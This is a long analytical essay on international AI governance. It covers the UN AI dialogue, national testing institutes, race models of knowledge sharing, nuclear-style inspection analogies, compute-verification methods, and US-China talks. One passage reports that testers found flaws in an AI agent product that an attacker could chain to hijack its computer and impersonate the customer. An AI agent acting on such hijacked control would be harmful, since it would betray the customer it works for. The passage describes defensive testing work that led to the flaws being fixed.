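The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others compare experience. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts it at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The United States had stayed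 away from the launch in September 2025, when it was the only country to push back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) records that it did send a working-level delegation to Geneva.

The countries that met in Geneva agreed on little about regulation. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as one theme that could lead to real commitments. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, but nearly every other group ranked safety first. So an advisory body that trains officials would be popular, though many of its members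 might care more about getting access to AI than about the risks of frontier models.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* had warned against letting the first session become two days of scripted national statements. Some participants at a Brookings discussion in late July still found the session abstract, though others thought it had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the panel's mandate lasts three years.

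### The safety report and the network of institutes

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned a separate review of the science, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. It covers only general-purpose AI. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

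National institutes do the practical testing. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched a network of them in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. The members later dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no treaty and no power over its members.

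Its main work so far has been a series of joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. The second, in early 2025, covered two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The third, that July, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

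These results are modest, but countries cannot compare evidence if the same model scores differently in London and Tokyo. Any later treaty that relied on test results would need this work first. The network is also probably the easiest advisory body to expand, because a new member needs only a few competent testers.

### The American institute

The Biden administration founded the US institute as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute is among the bodies best placed to learn about frontier AI because it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and, in May 2026, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft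 and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that the institute had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. A month before the AP article, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director.

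Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and attention, both of which it needs. For other countries, the more serious problem is that the institute no longer publishes. If it reports only to the White House, it can still advise the US government well, but its partners abroad learn nothing from it.

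The institute may also be losing its domestic role. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, and rules out any compulsory licence. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. Brookings found it unclear whether the institute would be able to use this access for its evaluations.

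### Buying capacity from the United States

The US government prefers to build other countries' capacity by selling them American AI. Kratsios announced loans, Tech Prosperity Corps volunteers and company partnerships in New Delhi to support these sales. Buyers can keep sensitive data within their borders and build their own products on top of the American technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

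A country learns a lot about AI by using it, and a health ministry with a working system and a trained volunteer is in a better position than one with a UN report. But running a system is a different skill from testing it. The American programmes are for customers, and a seller has little reason to train them to find faults in its product. The co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue made a similar distinction when they called for countries to move beyond access to AI and learn to develop and govern it.

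Buyers of foreign AI also depend on the seller's government. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July 2026 that the US administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged its hopes of exporting American AI.

### When sharing knowledge ends a race

Sharing knowledge could do harm if it helps a dangerous competitor catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, presents a mathematical model of when a leader in AI can end a race with a laggard by sharing knowledge.

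The leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every round, each country decides whether to give up 1 unit of benefit to do research. Research brings a chance of a discovery and a chance of an accident that hurts both countries. A discovery brings benefits in every later round. The leader gets the whole benefit if only it has the discovery, and the two countries split the benefit equally if both have it. At some unknown point, one more discovery is a breakthrough that ends the race. After that, the winner gains something and the loser loses something every round.

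The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either country breaks the deal, cooperation ends for good. If the deal holds, the leader is sure to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both expect half as many accidents per round as in a race, because only one of them is experimenting.

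Whether both countries want this deal depends on the size of the gap between them. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning, so it would rather race. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear and would rather keep its discoveries. In one numerical example, each discovery is worth 0.9 a round, winning is worth 1 a round and losing is worth -4. If the leader hands over a discovery that only it holds, it gives up half the benefit, or 0.45 a round. In return it avoids the danger of losing and the accidents that the laggard would cause, which would reduce the leader's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round.

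| Leader's advantage | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would stop | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would not share | Would stop | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If the penalty for losing is only 1 instead of 4, the leader won't share, whatever the gap, because it no longer fears the race enough. Surprisingly, a bigger prize can make the leader share out of fear of losing, whereas in a simple two-country game it makes cheating more tempting.

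A laggard that is far enough behind will stop voluntarily if ordinary AI has little value. But if ordinary AI is very valuable compared with the harm from accidents, no deal is possible, however large or small the gap. That may be the situation today, since companies are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI that falls well short of any final breakthrough.

The deal can hold without perfect inspection. Stafford and Trager tried one version in which the laggard could do research in secret, and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries and instead shared on a fixed schedule. The deal held under some conditions in both versions. For example, secret research was not worthwhile when the breakthrough was probably a long way off or accidents were likely. They still think real governments would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

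Paying the laggard to stop racing is sometimes less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. The gap grows while the payments continue, until the leader is so far ahead that it has no reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it races while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking a promise.

### Sharing with nothing in return

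In the example above, if a leader two discoveries ahead gave one away for nothing, its lead would shrink to one, and the laggard would then prefer to race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a related danger in another model. If the rivalry is only moderate, or the country behind has little ability, that country waits until it catches up with the leader before using a risky technology. Giving it knowledge could lead it to catch up, and so use the technology, sooner.

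The nuclear evidence is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, though one also found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely. Scholars still argue about whether the IAEA's bargain did more harm than good, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*.

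The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was at least a bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, and the two superpowers added guarantees of civilian nuclear technology before the General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. The historian Dane Swango doubts that Washington saw this as an exchange. But the countries giving up the bomb clearly wanted something in return, and they also accepted IAEA inspection as part of the bargain.

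An advisory body would share knowledge without asking countries to accept inspection or restraint. Sharing methods of training more powerful models would be unwise, because it could speed up a race and would give away the one incentive that might have secured an agreement. Methods of testing models, securing them and reporting accidents are much safer to share. Stafford and Trager count this sort of knowledge as part of what a leader can offer, but countries are unlikely to give up frontier AI in exchange for it. An advisory body can therefore make accidents less likely during a race, but it probably cannot end the race.

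Sharing even test results can be risky. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that revealing rivals' capabilities can let countries relax if they learn they are far apart, but leads them to take more risks if they learn they are close. An institute that publishes the scores of American and Chinese models side by side might have either effect.

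### What voluntary sharing has changed

Voluntary testing has made some products safer. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers reported more than a dozen other weaknesses to the company.

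In these cases the developer had every reason to cooperate, since no company wants criminals to hijack its product. Voluntary cooperation would be harder to get if a finding meant delaying a profitable release by six months, and the testers have no power to compel it. Twenty companies eventually signed a voluntary commitment, first announced at the 2024 Seoul summit, to publish a framework for managing severe risks. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve that had done so. That is a real change in conduct, but the other eight faced no penalty.

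Sharing best practice has changed governments more than companies. Before the Bletchley summit, hardly any government had its own team to test frontier models. A year later, enough governments had one to form the network. It is harder to show that these teams' evidence has changed laws. Britain's institute is good, but it did not quickly lead to a law on frontier models.

An advisory body cannot compel disclosure. The UN panel could analyse the Hugging Face break-in but had no right to demand OpenAI's records. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how the leading companies manage risks internally. In September President Trump asked those companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would check that they complied.

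Such a body also cannot detect a secret project, because it studies only what companies and governments choose to show it. The UN panel must leave out military AI, where governments have the strongest motives for secrecy.

### Nuclear operators and climate scientists

Peer review in the nuclear industry shows how well a voluntary system can work. The companies that run reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. In its peer reviews, engineers from other plants visit a power station for two or three weeks, watch the staff at work and give the managers a confidential report on its weaknesses. Managers can be frank with the visitors, who know the job and have no power to fine them.

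American operators had started their own version in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). For years its reviewers criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the national regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The reviewers then complained to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. Rees thought peer pressure worked largely because a regulator with real power backed it.

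AI companies have some of the same motives, since a disaster at one of them would bring public anger and tighter rules for all. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and could share their methods without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, researchers and investors.

Peer review can also take the place of stronger rules. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments review each other's reports but face no penalties. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to bring old reactors closer to the standards of new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

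The UN climate panel did lead to a stronger measure, a climate treaty. Governments created the panel in 1988, received its first assessment in 1990 and signed the treaty in 1992. They still use the panel's methods to count their emissions. Scientists could help governments agree that climate change was a problem, but could not get them to agree on who should pay to fix it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

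This history gives some support to Kratsios's fear that dialogue turns into governance, since a treaty followed within four years. But each step needed new consent. The US Senate approved the 1992 treaty, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered US withdrawal from both the treaty and the panel.

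## Could inspectors verify AI as they verify nuclear material?

A treaty restricting frontier AI would need verification, meaning checks based on evidence rather than trust. The IAEA has been developing such checks for nuclear material since 1957, and AI inspectors could borrow some of them. Inspectors could count chips fairly easily, but finding out what the chips were computing would be much harder, and judging whether the result was dangerous would be harder still.

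### Why nuclear specialists were sceptical

Nuclear specialists began objecting within weeks of OpenAI's proposal in May 2023. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible, and that nobody had yet shown how AI might destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also objected that private companies dominate AI and that an intangible technology is hard to safeguard.

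In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) focused on the physical differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have unique signatures that let inspectors detect secret work from tiny traces. AI is mostly software and has uses throughout the economy. Afina and Lewis thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more developers published their models.

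AI models are easy to copy. The published version of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors who find a store of plutonium intact know that nobody has taken any, but if they find a model where it should be, there could still be copies elsewhere.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in October 2026 that verification was "practically impossible" from a technical standpoint. In *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026), he blamed the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users, and how easily people can build a dual-use technology into other systems. However, he was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, which would require inspectors to account for every user. A rule for the largest training runs would affect only a few developers.

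There is also no agreed amount of compute that makes a model dangerous, whereas the significant quantity of plutonium is set at 8 kilograms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which would ban training above a fixed number of operations. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a factor of a thousand. Part of the gap exists because some of the drafters want to stop much more than others do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses training compute only as a proxy. Scher and Thiergart write that countries would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, but that the field does not understand AI safety well enough to say how.

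Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). The objection about private companies is still weaker than it looks, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors and fuel plants. A state that signs a safeguards agreement has to make its companies comply. Civilian use is not an obstacle in itself either, since nearly every site IAEA inspectors visit is civilian. Stewart's point about consensus is harder to answer. The break-in at Hugging Face gave governments a real incident to study, but they still disagree about how much worse the next one could be.

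In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write that the nuclear comparison "inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific governance". That may be true of the nuclear system as a whole, but some of its tools could still be useful on their own.

### What inspectors could count

Models are hard to track, but the chips that train them are physical objects that few factories can make. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and only three firms produce the fast memory they need. The supply of frontier AI chips is much more concentrated than the supply of nuclear material, since more than a dozen countries mine uranium.

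An agency could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the opportunity to do this is shrinking because chip production may spread to more countries. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production to stay concentrated for the next few years.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. It looked only for very large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work on ownership might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be 5 per cent of the total, but enough for about thirty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

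The number of sites would be manageable. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, and many of those did ordinary computing. The IAEA already covers about as many sites as the higher figure. The study probably missed some data centres, especially in China, and companies have built many more since. Even so, an agency could start with the largest few hundred without a much bigger staff than the IAEA's.

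### The IAEA's tools and their AI counterparts

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. For each equivalent, she asked how complex it would be, whether it needed countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready. The IAEA compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and what analysts learn elsewhere, so a state that makes a false declaration has to get it past several independent checks. Krawec wants AI inspectors to work in the same way.

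A nuclear operator must give the IAEA an itemised list of all the material at a site. The AI version would be a confidential inventory of the chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems in a data centre. Companies could easily write one, but Krawec rates this tool low on feasibility because nobody has the authority to demand it. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari lists these records among the tools that are ready now, though they don't cover companies that run their own chips.

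Voluntary declarations get a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. They could add the compute they used, the incidents they know of and the results of outside audits. But a company with something to hide can leave it out, so voluntary reports are most useful when inspectors can check them against other evidence.

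Krawec rates open-source research highest. The IAEA runs a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. Epoch AI has made a good start with its catalogue of data centres, compiled from building permits, company documents and satellite images.

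Chips should be easier to account for than nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers. But a chip can be where its owner declared it and still be training a forbidden model, so inspectors would also have to account for what the chips did, by comparing the operations a site could have performed with those its owner declared.

Those accounts would never balance exactly. Suppose a data centre has 320,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed. In 90 days it performs about 10²⁷ operations. If inspectors can measure this to within 5 per cent, they could miss 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is five times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, measured to within 1 per cent, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, or ten significant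 quantities. So the largest data centres would need the most precise instruments, or inspectors on site all the time.

Ansari considers physical inspection of data centres ready to use because it needs no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, compare the building with its declared design, see how its machines are connected and take some hardware away for examination. But inspections need many people, and inspectors cannot tell from looking at the machines which programs they are running.

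Cameras and seals have the same limitation. Existing ones could show whether anybody had moved or opened a machine since the last visit. In a nuclear store this is most of what inspectors need to know, because material that stays in a sealed container cannot become a bomb, but a sealed computer can go on working, so an AI seal would have to cover the software too. One possibility is secure boot, a feature of many chips meant to let them start only with approved system software. Another is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but the company designed them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari thinks they are too weak for an agreement between rivals.

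AI has no close equivalent to environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and look for particles of uranium or plutonium, because training a model leaves no such residue. The nearest substitute is to repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, redo the training on their own machines and check whether they got nearly the same result.

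Inspectors could check a developer's records of a training run by redoing only a small part of it. If the records were false for 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 100 intervals at random would find at least one false record 99.4 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be 63 per cent. Redoing 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month. But researchers still have to make the method reliable, and it works only on declared runs, whereas nuclear inspectors can detect an undeclared plant from a particle of uranium.

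Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, classify methods like this separately from those that depend on access. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one researcher's test of image-recognition software, which found every site above that size in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate secrecy would make any search harder.

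A large building that uses a lot of power doesn't necessarily contain AI chips. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Software can also be used to detect AI training from a computer's pattern of activity, and in one study it was right 95 per cent of the time when nobody was trying to disguise what the computer was doing. But if 10 out of 1,000 jobs were AI training, software with that accuracy would flag nearly all of them, along with about 50 jobs that weren't. Inspectors would need a quick way to clear those 50 without damaging anyone's business.

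### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed technical plan, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. It covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there were no undeclared data centres. A government that meant to cheat would do so where inspection was weakest, so even excellent checks on declared sites would be of little use if nobody looked for undeclared ones.

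Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. The first comes from security features built into the chips, the second from devices that record data passing between chips, and the third from sensors that measure the chips' power use and other physical signs. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A frontier model requires many people to work on it, any of whom might reveal a violation.

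The three layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. Nobody knows how well they would work, but none has to be very reliable on its own. If each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a violation and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49 per cent. They would not be fully independent, though, because whistleblowing and interviews would both work badly in a country where engineers are afraid to speak.

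The other three need research. Chip security has a mixed record. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technology for protecting computations. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the security features of current chips. They see more promise in separate devices, which engineers could design for security alone and attach to chips already in use. Both sides would have to examine these devices closely, since each would suspect the other of using them for spying or sabotage.

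A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would use equipment at the edge of the building to record all data passing between a data centre's computers and the outside world. One connection is easier to guard than thousands of chips. The record could later help inspectors check whether the owner had described the work honestly, but they could not determine from it alone whether the work broke any rule. The method also would not help them find undeclared sites.

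How much inspection an agency would need depends on the treaty. It is easier to verify that chips are switched off than that they are doing only permitted work, so a complete halt at known sites would be simpler to check than a rule about safety tests. Moderate rules therefore require more intrusive inspection than a strict ban, which is awkward for anyone who favors them.

### Inspecting a model without revealing it

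Confidentiality would matter more in AI than it usually does in nuclear safeguards. An inspector can learn how much plutonium is in a tank without being able to take it, but one who could copy a frontier model would have something that cost a great deal to train. The training methods are also valuable, and the data may include people's private information.

A list of a company's chips is much less sensitive than its models, so inspectors could see it with fewer precautions. For the models, Baker and colleagues suggest confidential computing, a technology that lets two parties use their data together without showing it to each other. The developer and the inspectors would first agree on a program. The developer would then supply the encrypted model, and the inspectors their encrypted test questions. A chip would run the program and produce a signed result. This would keep the model secret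 from the inspectors and prevent the developer from seeing the questions and preparing for them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

Alternatively, inspectors and the developer could build a small computing centre that both trusted. The inspectors would supply and guard its computers to be sure that nobody had altered them. The developer would control everything that left the room, and could release only a pass or fail for each test. A thousand such results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 700 billion bytes. Inspectors could therefore learn a good deal about a model's behaviour without being able to take away any useful part of the model.

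From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem in nuclear inspection. They developed instruments that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon it came from. The inspector would see only a red or green light. The three parties never put the system into regular use, which suggests that AI inspectors should not count on an instrument to settle a dispute about secrecy.

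Ansari reports that the versions of confidential computing available on AI chips do not yet support work spread over many chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Confidentiality also makes mistakes harder to correct, because inspectors cannot explain to a developer why its model failed a secret test without revealing the question.

### How long it would take, and what it would cost

Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Power monitoring, inspections and cloud companies' records are available now. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would most need, including tamper-resistant meters and proof of how a model was trained, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use 4 years after that. If the companies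 started now, enough chips would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

Some useful steps are much cheaper and quicker, such as checking a chip's location by sending it a coded question from a trusted server and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers could narrow down the location. A study that Ansari cites estimated that a network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and many existing chips could take part. This would help to show whether chips were still in the country where their owner had declared them.

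Replacing insecure chips would be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $600 billion, more than a thousand times the IAEA's annual budget. No government would pay that for inspection. A realistic agency would attach devices to old chips and wait for companies to replace the chips as they normally would.

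Governments could start research on verification before they agree on a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that early work would reduce the cost of verification and worries about security. It would also give negotiators tested equipment to discuss. The United States could fund this research without accepting an inspection agency, and would learn how its own chips might be misused.

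### A training run in numbers

A simple calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for, and why it keeps changing. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might use 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

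Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so the whole run draws about 45 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better algorithms and training data. People have usually estimated that the compute needed falls threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to that, including Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. At threefold a year, the same result would take about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after two years.

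More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI, the institute that drafted the agreement to stop, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though the headline figure depends on the author's subjective weights. The table applies Epoch AI's range to the same training run.

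| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Power after two years | Time until the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8,000 | 11 megawatts | 20 months |
| Threefold | 3,600 | 5 megawatts | 13 months |
| Tenfold | 320 | 450 kilowatts | 6 months |
| Fiftyfold | 13 | 18 kilowatts | 4 months |

The bottom row is probably too extreme. Epoch AI notes that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a rate measured near the frontier may not apply to a dozen chips. Some of the savings also come from training on the output of a larger model, which somebody has to build first. And companies may tune their models to do well on the tests used to measure progress. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, in less than two years a training run that satellites could easily find today would be close to the limit of what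 they can detect.

A fixed threshold would therefore cover less and less of what it was meant to cover. If the computation needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. To keep control of it, an agency would have to cut its threshold tenfold every year. It would soon be inspecting universities and small firms, and would then be unable to find the remaining sites. Tamper-resistant meters would come too late to help, because they could not be widespread for at least five and a half years. By then, even if the computation needed fell only threefold a year, the run would take only about 76 chips.

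Baker and colleagues accept that no agency could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They propose instead that inspectors monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capability spreads. The threshold could then rise as developers used more compute. If compute grew tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about a year behind. If it grew threefold a year, the gap would be about two years. That may be long enough to fix weaknesses in software that a new model can exploit, but it is probably too short to prepare every country for a new kind of biological weapon.

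### What inspectors would still miss

Monitoring only large training runs would leave several gaps. Inspectors would miss smaller runs, and developers can also spread a run over several sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and the method may never suit the largest. If it does, inspectors will have to rely less on finding large data centres and more on knowing who owns the chips.

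A training threshold also misses what a model gains after training, for instance when users give it better tools or more time to work on a problem. Inspectors of data centres might still notice this on a large scale, because running thousands of AI agents takes many chips. Baker and colleagues would therefore verify how companies use their models as well as how they train them, but this would bring inspectors much closer to customers' private business.

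Verification can do very little about models that anyone can download. Inspectors could check a new model before its release, if a treaty let them, but the seals and cameras that the IAEA uses would be no use afterwards, because people can copy a model at home, which they can't do with nuclear material.

Military secrecy may leave the largest gap in verification. The same chips can serve a chatbot or a weapons programme, and armed forces will not want foreign inspectors to find out which. Harack thinks that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political difficulties. Large military data centres are more promising, because inspectors could compare their chips and power use with a declared total without learning what the computers were for. This would show only how much computing took place. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some intrusion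 of this kind when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

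## Would the United States and China join, and could an agency enforce its rules?

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in. American companies build most frontier models and Chinese companies build most of the rest, so an inspection agency would need both governments' consent. In September 2026 the two governments agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to any inspections.

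### What China is offering

China sounds much keener than the United States on global governance. Its diplomats have told the Security Council and the G20 that the UN should have the central role in AI. That position commits China to very little, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments and China can veto any binding decision of the Security Council. UN inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre only if China signed a treaty that let them in, and it has not proposed one.

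China has founded an organisation of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and Guterres attended the ceremony. The members want to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua reports no duty to declare chips, admit inspectors or limit training. On that evidence the organisation is an advisory body, and China can host it without changing what its own developers do.

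A global AI agency may bring China influence. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

China's record on arms control suggests when it might accept stricter rules on AI. It joined the IAEA only in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, but it has let inspectors into its chemical plants since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds all its members equally. It has refused to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia, arguing that their arsenals are far larger. China is also behind in AI, so a freeze on training would preserve the American lead. Beijing would be more likely to accept an agreement that let it catch up or gave it better chips, but Washington would be least likely to sign an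 agreement on those terms.

### What the two governments wrote down

On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September 2026, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Two days later both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. The American version differs mainly in the name of the technology. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout, but *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call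 it "super intelligence".

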